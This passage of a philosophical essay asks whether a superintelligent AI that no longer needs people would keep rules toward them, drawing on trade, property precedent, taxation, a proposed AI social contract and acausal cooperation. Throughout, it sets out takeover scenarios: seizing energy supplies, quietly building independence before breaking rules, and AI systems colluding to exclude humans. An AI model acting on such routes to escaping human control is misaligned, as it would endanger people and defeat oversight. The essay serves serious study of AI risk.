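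There is some evidence that trade encourages peace between groups of people. Salib and Goldstein cite a review that found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies linking it with conflict. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But these groups could all hurt each other, so the findings are only weak evidence about how an agent that nobody can hurt would behave.

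Salib and Goldstein deliberately leave out AI systems strong enough to reliably overpower humanity. They would also deny AI systems any right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their abilities private, partly because a sudden gain in power would upset the balance that makes trade attractive. A dominant agent would receive a payoff of nearly 5,000 from an attack whether or not the humans fought back, and no court could hold it to a contract. It would keep trading only if it gained more from people's work than from taking everything they have.

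### A wage or the land

People might have something to sell even to an agent that does every job better than they do, because of comparative advantage. A party has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up less than others do to perform it. In Salib and Goldstein's example, Alice is a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. She could do her own taxes in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in fees. Betty, an accountant, takes an hour and charges $300, so Alice hires her even though Betty is slower. Similarly, an AI that wanted only to discover prime numbers might pay people to maintain its servers so that it could spend more of its own capacity on primes.

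This shows that Alice and Betty can agree on a price, but not that Betty can live on it. If Alice learns to do her taxes in six minutes, the most she will pay Betty is $100. Alice's hourly fee would have to rise fivefold to bring the limit back to $500. Betty's wage therefore depends on whether Alice's time gains value faster than Alice gets better at Betty's job.

The stronger agent's reasons to keep the rules also depend on what it is short of. An AI can copy itself, so its time is probably not scarce, but its computer chips or energy may be. People don't need specialised chips to live, so an AI short of chips could pay them well in other things. But people do need energy, and Salib and Goldstein concede that an AI short of energy would do the work itself, since it uses less energy than people do, and would have a strong incentive to seize the power supply and let people "starve in the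 dark".

The argument from comparative advantage also assumes that each side keeps what it owns. Suppose the marsh-keeper gains five cartloads of timber a season from the lexicographer's work on the sluices, after paying him, but could get eight from the land he lives on. She benefits from hiring him but would gain more by evicting him. Trade protects him only while his work is worth more to her than everything he uses. Ricardo's argument for trade between nations avoids this difficulty because it doesn't include the option of one nation removing the other.

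People could arrange for an AI to lose more by evicting them. Salib and Goldstein mention a system that would automatically destroy resources the AI valued if it took over. This might deter an AI that couldn't disable the system first. But like the lexicographer's torch in the previous section, it would also give the AI a reason to strike before the system was ready.

### The danger of setting a precedent

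Robin Hanson argues for sharing laws, not values, with powerful machines. He reasons that if the machines keep the peace among themselves under the same law that protects people, people can live on what they own even when they have no useful skills left to sell. Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, suggests that the machines might not simply change the law, because strong agents that rob the weak endanger the property system they use among themselves.

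Guive Assadi, who works at the AI company Mechanize, defends a similar view in AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an interview with the podcast's host, Daniel Filan. Unlike Salib and Goldstein, he doesn't assume that AI systems will want to employ people, who could live entirely on rents and dividends. He says the other 49 US states could seize all the property in Alaska, which he values at about a trillion dollars, and share it out. They have enough votes to change the Constitution, and Alaska couldn't defeat them in a war. He thinks they hold back because everyone else would worry about losing their own property next, and people who expect to lose their property have little reason to work or invest.

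His historical example is war communism, the Bolshevik policy of confiscating almost all of Russia's land and factories after 1917. By his figures, industrial output fell by 80 per cent and the grain harvest by 40 per cent, and Moscow and what is now St Petersburg lost almost 60 per cent of their people. The country was also fighting a civil war, so confiscation can't explain all of these losses. And the Bolsheviks took property from the people running the farms and factories. Taking it only from people who produced nothing might do much less damage to an economy.

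The argument is more persuasive if people own little. If AI systems owned 99 per cent of everything and people owned 1 per cent, taking people's share would make the AI systems about 1 per cent richer. This would be worthwhile only if the resulting alarm among the AI systems reduced the value of their existing property by less than that. People might therefore be safer with a small share of a huge economy than with a large share, provided that robbing them would alarm the AI systems.

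Filan doubts that self-interest would stop AI systems from robbing people, because they could agree to exclude only those who produce nothing. Assadi replies that today's useful AI will one day be obsolete. He imagines three kinds of AI, the weakest of which still has work to do. If these weak systems help rob people for being useless, they set a precedent that others can apply to them once newer models have replaced them. They might therefore prefer a rule that lets the obsolete keep their savings.

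This reply depends on AI systems continuing to become obsolete. If the systems or their owners can upgrade old models, none has to fear retirement. Assadi asks why people couldn't have upgrades too. Filan points out in the AXRP interview that engineers can record an AI's training data and inspect its artificial neurons far more easily than anyone can inspect a brain, so upgrades may be much easier for machines. The reply also doesn't apply to a dominant agent that can prevent anyone from building its successor.

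The interview also discusses the British settlement of Tasmania, which looks like a counterexample. The British arrived in 1803, and within about thirty years they had taken most of the island and killed or removed nearly all of its Aboriginal people. This didn't make the settlers less confident in their own land titles. One important difference is that Assadi wants AI systems to join an existing property system and come to rely on it before they are strong enough to do without people. The Aboriginal Tasmanians never belonged to the settlers' system, so robbing them broke no rule that the settlers used among themselves.

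A fairer test would involve victims who did belong. Salib and Goldstein quote the historian Pieter Emmer on Portugal, where the Inquisition confiscated the assets of merchants of Jewish descent. Anyone who had lent money to such a merchant couldn't recover it after his arrest, so foreign traders became reluctant to deal with Portuguese merchants in general. The damage spread much as Assadi would predict, but it didn't stop the Inquisition, which kept the assets while others bore most of the loss. The alarm caused by a robbery won't restrain the agents that profit from it if the resulting losses fall on others.

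### A rule that excludes only humans

Strong agents could try to avoid alarming one another by agreeing on exactly whom they may rob. American slaveholders' property was secure for generations while the law treated other people as part of it, and the law was clear enough about who could be enslaved that white owners had little fear of it happening to them. AI systems might adopt a rule that protects every AI, however obsolete, and no human, so that an old model would have no reason to take the treatment of humans as a warning about its own future.

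In Filan's summary, Assadi considers three such alternatives to ordinary property rights: rights for one extremely intelligent AI, rights only for AI systems with a superhuman ability to coordinate, and rights for AI systems simply because they are AI. Assadi argues that none of them is viable. The third is the most worrying for people, because it requires only that AI systems can trust one another not to change later who has rights. If AI systems could check each other's intentions by reading each other's code, as the cooperating programs described in an earlier section do, they would have less need of a general rule against robbing the weak.

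The boundary between humans and AI systems might be harder to draw than it looks. In the AXRP interview, Filan accepts that a digital copy of a human mind would count as human, and Assadi suggests that such a copy could be upgraded much as an AI can. Anyone writing a rule that excluded humans would have to decide how it applied to these copies and to AI systems built partly from them. Humans would be safer if the two groups were so mixed, through joint companies, shared debts and copied minds, that nobody could rob one without harming the other.

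The strong could also avoid the alarm by taxing people instead of robbing them outright. Suppose everyone's property yields 5 per cent a year and AI systems, which have the votes, impose a yearly tax of 4 per cent on all property, including their own. Someone who owns property worth 100 and does no work keeps an income of 1. If he needs 2 to live on, he has to sell some property every year until none is left. The AI systems can make up their own losses from wages and spend the revenue on things that only they use. The tax is legal, applies to everyone equally and seizes nobody's estate, so it gives an AI with a job little reason to worry. The argument from precedent works best against sudden and total confiscation, but a patient agent can take property gradually.

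### Rivals and the freedom to leave

If people can move from one strong power to another, each power has a reason to treat them tolerably. Thompson (2026) models this competition in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*. A superintelligence wants zinc to make paperclips and gives no weight to human welfare. People own the zinc and can't punish the superintelligence for taking it, but equally strong rivals control the neighbouring areas.

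Each season the superintelligence can buy zinc, steal all of it, or skim, which means taking so little that people prefer to stay. If it steals, people move part of their production to a rival's area and never bring it back. Let *S* be what it gains in the season when it steals everything, *T* what it gains each season by skimming, and *s* what it can still take each season after people have left. *S* is the largest of these and *s* the smallest. The reasoning is then the same as in the neighbours' repeated game, with flight in place of retaliation, and skimming is at least as good as stealing when

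δ ≥ (*S* − *T*)/(*S* − *s*).

δ is again the weight on the next season. If *S* is 10, *T* is 6 and *s* is 2, the superintelligence skims if δ is at least 0.5. If fewer people can leave, so that *s* is 5, δ must be at least 0.8.

Thompson assumes that even the zinc left after an exodus is worth more to the superintelligence than honest trade, so it never buys anything. Competition therefore limits how much it takes but doesn't make it keep the rules that people would want. He also assumes that rivals will take less from newcomers, perhaps because they want less zinc or are more benevolent. People can leave only if they survive the theft, so a power that killed them and kept the mines would face no exodus, much as Fearon's gunslinger faces no retaliation from a man he has shot.

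### A single power or a cartel

People who can't leave, because there is only one power or because several have agreed not to compete, are in a worse position. Thompson argues that they may still escape complete plunder. He draws on the economist Mancur Olson, who observed that a ruler with a secure hold on a country has an "encompassing interest" in its prosperity. If the superintelligence takes everything this season, people have little reason to mine zinc next season. It can do better with a tax that leaves them enough to keep working. The same condition applies as before, except that *s* is now low because people have stopped producing, not because they have left.

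Thompson expects a superintelligence to meet this condition, because it has no natural lifespan and most of its existence lies in the future. It might even bind itself to a fixed tax or a cap on its share, since people who trusted it would produce more. This comes closest to giving a dominant agent a reason to keep rules. But Thompson admits that the same reasoning could lead it to own slaves and look after them well enough to keep them productive.

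A cartel is less secure than a single ruler because each member could attract people by secretly offering a lower tax, which the other members would have to detect and punish. But if people aren't worth attracting, members have no reason to undercut each other, and the cartel needs no policing.

The argument about taxes also assumes that only people can work the mines. Suppose that the superintelligence collects 6 a season in tax, and that it could pay 20 once to build machines that would bring in 8 a season from the same mines, starting next season. If δ is 0.9, the extra 2 a season is worth 18 to it, which is less than the price of the machines, so it keeps the people. If δ is 0.95, the extra income is worth 38, so it builds the machines. With the earlier figures, people are safe only if δ lies between 0.5 and about 0.91, because the superintelligence plunders them if δ is lower and replaces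 them if δ is higher.

Thompson anticipates this objection, arguing that a superintelligence may have better uses for its capacity than mining, so people will keep a comparative advantage in that work. That may be true for a while, but it makes taxation depend on the same uncertain condition as trade. His list of conditions for the worst outcome (no credible sanctions, no exit and a short-sighted superintelligence) should therefore also include the possibility of a patient superintelligence that no longer needs people to produce anything.

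Thompson's last case is a superintelligence that can take from people only once, so it has no future revenue to protect. People could respond by producing only what they need to live. Since nobody can steal zinc that people haven't mined yet, the superintelligence may prefer to pay in advance for more. He takes this idea from the economist Peter Leeson's study of bandits in precolonial west central Africa. If a delivery of zinc is worth 3 when it arrives and ignoring people is worth 2, the superintelligence pays as long as it values the later delivery at two-thirds or more of an immediate one. People can withhold their labour, but not land or sunlight, which exist whether they work or not.

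A superintelligence that needed nothing from people would have no reason to rob them, but it might still poison their air while it pursued its goal. Thompson suggests that people could pay it to stop, and that the greater the harm, the more they would be willing to pay. But it isn't clear what they could pay with if it needs nothing they have.

### Mutual policing and dependence

Sekatskaya (2026) argues in *Against Coercion* that an AI would attempt a takeover mainly because people can turn it off. She proposes a "Synthetic Social Contract" to remove this motive. The contract would make deleting an AI a crime and give the AI ownership of its weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) and of the computing power it needs to exist. In return, the AI would obey the law and pay taxes.

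A superintelligence with these rights could use them to safely prepare a takeover. Sekatskaya gives several reasons why it would stay loyal, and they don't all depend on the same facts.

| Reason to stay loyal | If it no longer needs human infrastructure | If it no longer fears other AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| The law protects it from deletion | Remains if someone could still delete it | Lapses unless humans could still delete it |
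| Other AI systems would help to stop a takeover | Remains | Lapses |
| A war would damage the power grids and factories it relies on | Lapses | Remains |
| Human society would be costly and difficult to simulate | Remains if it wants what that society produces | Remains if it wants what that society produces |
| It has come to value people, or has goals that include them | Remains | Remains |

The last reason is the most durable, but it depends on what the AI values. Contractarians wanted an argument that would work even for an agent that valued only paperclips. Sekatskaya doubts that a superintelligence trained on human culture would have so narrow a goal, and she may be right. But many less absurd goals would still give it no reason to care whether people survived.

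The first reason is that the contract offers benefits, such as protection from deletion. That protection is valuable only to an AI that people can delete, which is roughly the situation today. The contract is therefore most attractive to AI systems while they are weak, and a hypothetical agreement won't hold them to it once they are strong.

Sekatskaya expects many AI systems of different designs to police one another. If one tried to seize power, the rest would share an interest in stopping it, and unlike people they could match its speed. This is plausible if the rebel threatens everyone, but it might threaten only people and offer the other systems a share. Suppose there are five equally strong AI systems, including the rebel, people own property worth 10, and each system that helped to stop the rebel would lose 1 in the fight. If the rebel offers to divide the property equally among the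 five, each system gets 2 by joining it and loses 1 by opposing it. The systems will defend people only if they expect to be robbed next, so mutual policing depends on the argument from precedent. They can also protect their own right not to be deleted without extending any rights to people.

Dependence on human infrastructure may be the strongest reason at first. Sekatskaya points out that digital minds rely on human society for electricity, supply chains and legal institutions, so a war could destroy what they run on. She grants that an advanced system might eventually automate all of this with robots, but asks why it would risk a war when it could live in peace. A superintelligence could avoid the risk by waiting. The contract lets it earn money and own property, so it could buy the robots, build its own power stations and become independent without breaking any rules. By the time it had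 a reason to break them, people might have nothing left to withhold from it. This is the problem of relying on promises from a party whose power is growing, and the contract itself contributes to that growth.

She argues that no simulated copy of human civilisation would be as rich as the original, and that trying to make one would take a lot of resources and be unreliable. If so, an AI that was curious about people would have a reason to keep some of them. It wouldn't need to keep all of them, or to let them go on owning most of the planet.

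### When all four reasons fail

The four mechanisms are less separate than they look, because they depend mainly on two conditions. Trade, taxation and dependence all require people to produce something that the stronger agent couldn't get with fewer resources by other means, once it counts the land and energy people use. Precedent, competition and mutual policing all require other strong agents that would object to robbery or gain by sheltering its victims. Those agents no longer protect people if one of them can defeat the rest, or if they all agree to exclude only people from the rules and can trust one another not to exclude anyone else later.

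| | Other strong agents would resist or compete | No strong agent would resist or compete |
|---|---|---|
| The agent needs what people produce | All four mechanisms can work | Trade or taxation, on the agent's terms |
| The agent can replace what people produce | Precedent and mutual policing | None |

People are in danger in the last case only if the agent also wants something they have or pursues its goals in a way that harms them. A marsh-keeper with no use for the rest of the valley might leave the lexicographer in peace indefinitely, but she might also flood his house without noticing. The agent must also be able to take what it wants with little loss to itself, since people who could still do serious damage could bargain with it.

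An agent can reach the last case without being hostile or short-sighted. A patient one is more likely to reach it, because it will invest in replacing the people it depends on. An agent could lose one restraint and keep the other for a long time. It might have the strongest weapons but still need miners, or be self-sufficient but still face rivals of equal strength. But much the same abilities would let an AI defeat its rivals and run mines and power stations by itself, so the two restraints could disappear at about the same time.

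## Agreement when nobody is sure of being strongest

A strong agent can safely do without rules only if it is sure to win its fights. If it sometimes loses, it also gains something from a ban on fighting. How much it gains depends on how often it loses and how much harm each defeat does. In *Cooperation Un-Veiled* (2014), the essayist Scott Alexander describes an imaginary society simple enough for this gain to be calculated.

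### A hundred men in order of strength

The society consists of a hundred men, from Mr. 1, the weakest, to Mr. 100, the strongest. They meet in random pairs, and at each meeting the stronger man can oppress the weaker one at no risk to himself. A god enforces any agreement the men make but does not otherwise intervene, so the only question is who would sign.

Someone proposes banning oppression in which the victim loses exactly as much as the oppressor gains. Mr. 25 is the victim in about three-quarters of his meetings and loses about 50 units per hundred meetings, so he favors the ban. Mr. 99 gains about 98 units, so he opposes it. But even Mr. 99 might want to ban something crueller, such as breaking a man's ribs to relieve a bad mood. If this hurts the victim more than a hundred times as much as it helps the attacker, one beating in a hundred meetings outweighs everything Mr. 99 gains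 from the other ninety-nine. It looks as if every man except Mr. 100 would sign some agreement, though stronger men would agree to ban only worse abuses.

Alexander then shows that all these agreements fall apart. The first ban unravels as follows.

1. Mr. 51 and everyone above him refuse, because they win more often than they lose.
2. Mr. 50 is now the strongest man who might sign. Everyone who could oppress him has refused, so he would give up oppressing the men below him and get no protection in return. He refuses too.
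3. That leaves Mr. 49 as the strongest, and he refuses for the same reason.
4. The refusals continue down to Mr. 2. Mr. 1 may as well sign, but he has nobody to oppress.

The ban on breaking ribs unravels in the same way, starting with Mr. 100. The severity of the abuse makes no difference, because the strongest remaining signatory always gives protection and receives none. It also doesn't help if each man agrees to protect those below him only if those above him do the same, because Mr. 100 still has no reason to join, so Mr. 99 doesn't either. Alexander calls the original result stupid and compares it to the repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, where cooperation also unravels one step at a time.

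### When the weaker man sometimes wins

The unravelling depends on the stronger man always winning. Alexander suggests a variant in which a man's chance of winning is his own strength divided by the two men's combined strength. He doesn't work it out, so the figures below are not his. If each man's strength equals his number, Mr. 100 beats Mr. 50 in two fights out of three and barely has an advantage over Mr. 99. Across all 99 opponents, he loses about 31 per cent of his fights.

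A ban on oppression benefits an agent who wins 69 per cent of his fights if he would lose more from the other 31 per cent than he would gain from the fights he wins. The ban meets this condition for any oppression that harms the victim more than about 2.25 times as much as it benefits the oppressor (the agent's chance of winning divided by his chance of losing, before rounding).

| | Fights lost if the stronger always wins | Fights lost if strength only improves the odds | Ratio of harm to gain above which the second man-to-man rule makes a ban worthwhile |
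|---|---|---|---|
| Mr. 10 | 91% | 77% | 0.3 |
| Mr. 50 | 51% | 45% | 1.2 |
| Mr. 75 | 25% | 37% | 1.7 |
| Mr. 100 | 0% | 31% | 2.25 |

Stealing a wallet might bring the thief $20 in cash and cost the victim $60 once he has replaced his cards. The victim loses three times what the thief gains, so all hundred men do better under a ban on stealing wallets. Each man can see this, whatever his goals, by comparing what he would gain as the thief with what he would lose as the victim.

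This ban would also hold if Mr. 100, the strongest man, refused to sign. Mr. 99 would then be the strongest signatory, but he would still gain protection from 98 weaker men who could otherwise beat him about 31 per cent of the time.

The weakest men are less secure than this suggests, because Mr. 100 might prefer a narrower ban. He loses only about 19 per cent of his fights against the weaker half of the society, so he would rather keep robbing them unless the harm of being robbed is more than about 4.2 times the gain from robbing. When only wallets are at stake, he and roughly the thirty strongest men would do best under a pact that protected only the stronger half. The chance of losing a fight gives him a reason to prefer a general ban to no ban, but he would need another reason to include men who hardly threaten him.

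His reason to support a ban also weakens as he gets stronger. If his strength were 1,000 instead of 100, he would lose fewer than 5 per cent of his fights and would support a general ban only on oppression that did at least about 20 times as much harm as good. A dominant agent would require such a high ratio that it would support very few rules.

### Alliances

In Alexander's third variant, the men can gang up. He thinks kings behave tolerably partly because their subjects might otherwise overthrow them, but he points out that the powerful can also band together to oppress the weak more effectively.

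Both are possible among the hundred men if allies add their strengths together. The fourteen weakest men have a combined strength of 105, enough to beat Mr. 100. But the thirty strongest have 2,565, more than the other seventy put together, who have 2,485. This ruling alliance is precarious because if Mr. 71, its weakest member, changed sides, the others would be stronger by 2,556 to 2,494. The seventy therefore have good reason to make him an offer, and his allies to outbid them.

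Alexander suspects that nobody could calculate how the bargaining would end. He suggests treating this as a further source of uncertainty, since a man who isn't sure of ending up on the winning side has more reason to support rules against oppression. This is plausible where alliances shift easily, but less so where the strong can recognise one another and have stayed united for generations. The argument fails if one man is stronger than all the rest combined, which for Mr. 100 would take a strength of more than 4,950.

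### Ignorance that a strong party can refuse

Rawls's veil of ignorance also makes everyone uncertain of being strongest, but only because he stipulates it. The economist John Harsanyi had earlier proposed a similar device, in which each person chooses rules as if he had an equal chance of being anyone in the society. Among the hundred men, such a chooser would ban all oppression that harms the victim more than it benefits the oppressor, because this maximises his average prospects. Rawls refused to let his parties rely on such probabilities and had them protect the worst position they might occupy. Since Mr. 1 is only ever a victim, they would presumably ban much more oppression.

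Alexander objects that there is no veil. The King knows that he is King and would like to keep oppressing people. A contractualist can answer that the King ought to disregard his position out of respect for his subjects, but a contractarian can't, because the King makes no mistake in reasoning when he uses what he knows. Mr. 100, by contrast, has to accept his 31 per cent chance of losing, because it is a fact about his fights and he would be worse off if he ignored it.

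Real uncertainty can also be about rank. Suppose the stronger man always wins, as in the original society, but the men don't know their numbers. Someone who is 90 per cent sure of being stronger than whoever he meets has reason to support a ban on anything that does more than nine times as much harm as good. If he is 99 per cent sure, the threshold rises to 99 times. He also has reason to find out his number in secret. If he signed while unsure and the god enforces the agreement, learning his number afterwards won't help him. Without the god, he has reason to comply only while he remains unsure.

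### Acting alike without meeting

A dominant agent may know that nobody nearby can resist it and still be unsure how it compares with agents elsewhere in the universe. It might later meet a stronger one that has learned how it treated the weak. Suppose robbing its neighbours is worth 10 and being spared by the stronger agent is worth 5,000. It should then hold back if there is more than a one-in-500 chance that doing so will save it. But it has to guess what the stronger agent would reward. A stronger agent that only wanted the dominant agent's resources would take them regardless of how it had behaved, and one that disliked the neighbours might punish it for sparing them.

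A more speculative argument applies even if the two agents never meet. It relies on superrationality, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's 1983 term for the idea that people who reason alike should expect to choose alike, and should take this into account when they choose. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) gives a simplified version of Hofstadter's game, in which twenty people who can't communicate each choose between giving $2 to every other player and taking $5 for themselves. In this twenty-player prisoner's dilemma, each player gets $5 if they all take the money and $38 if they all give. A player who is confident that the others think as she does can treat her own decision to give as evidence that they will give too.

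The same reasoning can apply to the marsh-keeper and the lexicographer. If he chooses as she does with probability *p*, their original payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 give her an expected 3*p* from holding back and 5 − 4*p* from raiding. Holding back is better if *p* is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent.

Superrationality has the same difficulty as the hundred men when the players know their ranks. In a game Oesterheld calls the donation ladder, the players stand in a long line, and each can either give $5 to the next in line or keep $2. If nobody knows their place, each probably has someone in front who reasons the same way, so giving makes sense. If they know their places, the first player has nobody in front and keeps the money. The second foresees this and keeps hers too, and so on down the line.

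Oesterheld's solution is for the players to be "updateless", meaning that they follow the policy they would have committed to before learning their places. This works like Rawls's veil of ignorance, except that it is supposed to follow from a theory of rational choice and not from respect for others. But Oesterheld concedes that a first player who isn't already updateless gains by keeping the money once she knows her place.

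Oesterheld applies this to civilisations that hide from one another, so that none knows which is the most powerful. One civilisation discovers a primitive neighbour, and its leader's advisers recommend destroying the neighbour for its resources. Ordinary reasoning about consequences may support them, because the neighbour can't retaliate. But if the leader thinks that stronger civilisations reason much as hers does, she can take her own mercy as evidence that they would be merciful to her. He adds that if every civilisation advertised its strength, the strongest would see that it had nothing to fear.

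### Cooperation in a large universe

Agents can cooperate this way even at great distances if they care about what happens far away. Oesterheld's larger proposal, now known as evidential cooperation in large worlds, assumes the universe is large enough to contain many agents who reason alike but want different things. One may have almost eliminated suffering in its region, while another has filled its own with art and neglected the suffering there. Each could do a lot for the other's goal while giving up little of its own. They can't exchange messages or enforce a deal, but an agent that helps the other's goal gains evidence that agents like the other are doing the same.

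An agent also does not have to be able to repay those who help it. If it helps one group, it can take this as evidence that a different group, which it could never help, will help it. The weakness of a dominant agent's neighbours therefore matters less to whether it should help them, since any reward would come from others.

How large a sacrifice this could justify depends on what the agent believes about the others. Treutlein (2023) shows in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* that the agent has to weight both the gains and the losses by those beliefs. Suppose a paperclip collector thinks that three-quarters of the agents whose choices resemble its own also want paperclips, and the rest want something else. If it compromises, it should expect the other paperclip collectors to compromise too, so it loses paperclips in all their regions. It therefore gains only if each agent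 of the other kind provides more than three times as many paperclips as each paperclip collector gives up. If it thinks all the agents whose choices resemble its own want paperclips, it has nobody to trade with.

Even agents who accept this reasoning still have to settle the terms without talking. Treutlein treats the choice of a compromise as a bargaining problem and suggests that Nash's solution might be the obvious choice. But it isn't clear what the no-agreement point should be when there is no negotiation that could fail. A group of agents could also sometimes do better by leaving the general compromise and cooperating only among themselves, like the strong men who prefer a pact that leaves out the weak.

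### Norms for strangers

The AI researcher Andrew Critch thinks such agents would agree on general norms more readily than on particular trades. In *Acausal normalcy* (Critch, 2023), he argues that civilisations with no contact can reason about which rules most others would endorse, and he calls these rules acausal norms. They could use written arguments, including the kind of proofs that let FairBots cooperate, and this would take much less computation than simulating one another. His main candidates are norms about respecting boundaries, such as asking for consent before entering someone's home or visiting another civilisation's planet. He expects many kinds of beings to recognise such rules because any being needs some boundary between itself and its surroundings.

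Critch develops the idea in *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (2026). He imagines asking beings from every successful civilisation whether stealing is good or bad, when all of them are trying to give the most common answer. A short argument for "bad" is that a group whose members constantly had to guard their supplies would struggle to plan or grow. Any argument for "good" would have to be much more contrived. Each being can expect the others to notice this, so they settle on "bad", much as strangers who have to meet in Paris might all go to the Eiffel Tower.

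This might explain how agents with nothing in common could identify the same norm, but they might still not follow it. Critch distinguishes recognising a norm from endorsing it and from adhering to it. He thinks most agents have reason to adhere because others will then find them easier to cooperate with. That is a good reason for an agent that needs partners, but a dominant agent could recognise the norm against stealing and still steal. In the earlier essay, Critch says he strongly suspects that AI systems would not automatically discover and obey acausal norms.

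The choice of question also affects the answer. A reader commenting on *Schelling Goodness* proposes asking separately about stealing from one's own group and stealing from outsiders. Civilisations might then agree that the first is bad and the second is good. In a comment on *Acausal normalcy*, Wei Dai asks why civilisations would adopt norms at all when they could combine their goals into one and pursue that. Critch replies that combining goals is risky because a party could exaggerate its preferences to get more, so the parties would first need rules for combining them.

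Wei Dai also suggests that most of the agents may be AI systems that other civilisations built by accident and failed to control. A compromise among them might devote our region to whatever they want. People here would benefit only if enough of those agents cared about beings like us, or if the compromise included a general rule about sparing the weak. One reviewer of *Acausal normalcy* makes a related point by joking that most civilisations may hate logarithmic spirals, in which case there is a norm against them that nobody on Earth has noticed.

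### Whether one choice is evidence about another

The arguments from resemblance all depend on a decision theory that many philosophers reject. Under evidential decision theory, an agent chooses the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out, including what similar agents will do. Under causal decision theory, it considers only what its act would bring about. A dominant agent that follows the causal theory will reason that sparing its neighbours has no effect on a distant galaxy, so it may as well take what they have.

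According to Treutlein, functional decision theory and some variants of causal decision theory also support cooperation between identical programs. But the dispute remains open. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) argues that defecting is correct in a prisoner's dilemma between similar people who know little about how the other decides. A dominant agent would usually know even less about agents it has never observed.

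Language models also differ on this. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a one-off prisoner's dilemma and gave them a score for how similar they were to the other player. Six cooperated more as the score rose, and always cooperated once it was high enough. GPT-5.4 mini always defected, even at 100 per cent. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80 per cent and not at all above that. Cooperation was also much harder with more than two players. In further tests, some models responded even to scores that were random noise, so part of the cooperation can't have come from sound reasoning about evidence.

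The same researchers cite evaluations by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, in which more capable models expressed more favourable attitudes towards evidential decision theory. If that trend continues, a very powerful AI might take these arguments more seriously than most people do. It would still have to care about distant places and believe its choices resembled those of the agents there.

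### Who counts as a participant

A reader of *Acausal normalcy* asks why other civilisations would treat humans well when humans can contribute so little. Oesterheld would answer that when an agent helps weaker agents, that can still be evidence that stronger agents will help it. He warns against looking for convenient ways to exclude others, because an agent that does so should expect similar agents to look for ways to exclude it. This resembles the fear of setting a precedent, but it applies even if nobody observes the exclusion.

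But Oesterheld makes an exception for agents that don't cooperate superrationally. Superrational agents can safely exclude them, since each knows that this rule will never be used against it. Most people have never considered whether their choices are evidence about what strangers in other galaxies will do, and animals and infants can't consider it. A dominant agent that applied the rule strictly could therefore cooperate with its distant counterparts and still take everything from the people near it.

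The reviewer of *Acausal normalcy* also raises the possibility that humans are not advanced enough to count as participants, or that they have already disqualified themselves by the way they treat animals.

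## Whether the rules bind an agent that gains nothing from them

Suppose the marsh-keeper has none of the reasons for restraint in the last two sections. She doesn't need the lexicographer's work, no rival would object if she robbed him, she is certain to win, and she doesn't treat her choices as evidence about what anyone else will do. She wants his meadow for her herons. Someone who says that the rules don't bind her could mean three different things:

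- She has no motive to comply. Nothing she wants or feels would lead her to leave the meadow alone.
- She has no reason to comply. She could know all the facts, think clearly and still make no mistake by taking it.
- She does no wrong by taking it.

One of these claims can be true when another is false. A smoker may have a good reason to stop but not want to. The lexicographer may think his neighbour wrongs him without thinking she has misunderstood her own interests.

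### What a contractarian has to accept

An agent who gains nothing from the rules may still have a motive to follow them, depending on her psychology. A marsh-keeper who pities her neighbour may leave him alone however strong she is. But contractarians start with parties who need not care about one another, so they can't count on pity.

Contractarians have less room to argue that the agent has a reason to follow the rules, because they usually hold that an agent's reasons come from its own goals. If taking the meadow serves her goals best, even counting every later consequence, she has no reason to leave it. Gauthier's argument for constrained maximization doesn't help, because it applies to agents who gain by being trusted, and she needs nobody's trust. A contractarian could insist that some reasons apply to her whatever she wants, but could then appeal to those reasons directly and would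 hardly need a bargain.

The claim about wrongdoing is harder to settle. If moral rules are those that each party would agree to because each gains, there are no such rules between these two, so nothing she does to him can break one. A contractarian might reply that the people of the valley have a rule against raiding, which she breaks whether or not she accepts it. Philippa Foot made a similar point in 1972 by comparing morality with etiquette, whose rules apply even to a man who cares nothing for them, though he may have no reason to obey them. Bernard Williams likewise thought we could call a man who mistreats his wife selfish or brutal without claiming that he has a reason to change.

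This reply lets contractarians still call the marsh-keeper's conduct wrong, but it gives up much of what made contractarianism attractive. The theory was supposed to show that anyone who did wrong was also failing by their own standards. The marsh-keeper isn't failing by hers, so a contractarian has to accept that she has no reason to comply, and can then say either that she does no wrong or that she does a wrong she has no reason to avoid.

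### People with nothing to offer

Philosophers who object to this result have mostly had ill and disabled people in mind. In *Theories of Justice* (1989), the political philosopher Brian Barry contrasted justice as mutual advantage with justice as impartiality. He pointed out that people ordinarily think justice matters most when power is very unequal, but under a theory of mutual advantage, justice no longer applies in those cases.

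The philosopher Allen Buchanan drew a related distinction in "Justice as Reciprocity versus Subject-Centered Justice" (1990). If justice is reciprocity, only those who can contribute to cooperation have a claim on what it produces. On the subject-centred view, which he defended, people's claims rest on their needs and on capacities unrelated to how useful or dangerous they are to others. He also argued that a person's ability to contribute depends partly on how a society organises cooperation. For example, Eriksson's *Sharing with the vulnerable?* (2022) notes that someone who can't walk is much less disabled in a place with ramps than in one with stairs. But self-interested people would build the ramps only if the extra work they gained was worth more to them than the cost.

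Gauthier accepted the exclusion. Sugden (2019), in *Hume’s theory of justice and Vanderschraaf’s Vulnerablity Objection*, quotes his admission that animals, the unborn and people with severe congenital disabilities "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality". Gauthier told readers who found this offensive to ask what weight their intuitions could have if morality was part of rational choice. His position is consistent, but anyone who accepts it must also exclude the lexicographer, who is healthy and skilled and falls outside this morality only because his neighbour has become so strong.

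Sugden thinks the exclusion is less shocking in Hume's theory, because Hume recognises obligations of humanity as well as justice. In Hume's view, a father has a duty to care for his children and a rich man has a duty to help the destitute. Sugden argues that these duties are no weaker than the duty to repay a debt, and differ only in the feelings that produce them. Hume thinks an obligation exists because people disapprove of those who ignore it, so onlookers who sympathised with the lexicographer could condemn the marsh-keeper even if she felt nothing. Hume can therefore say that she acts wrongly, but he doesn't show that she has a reason to stop.

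### Vanderschraaf's reply

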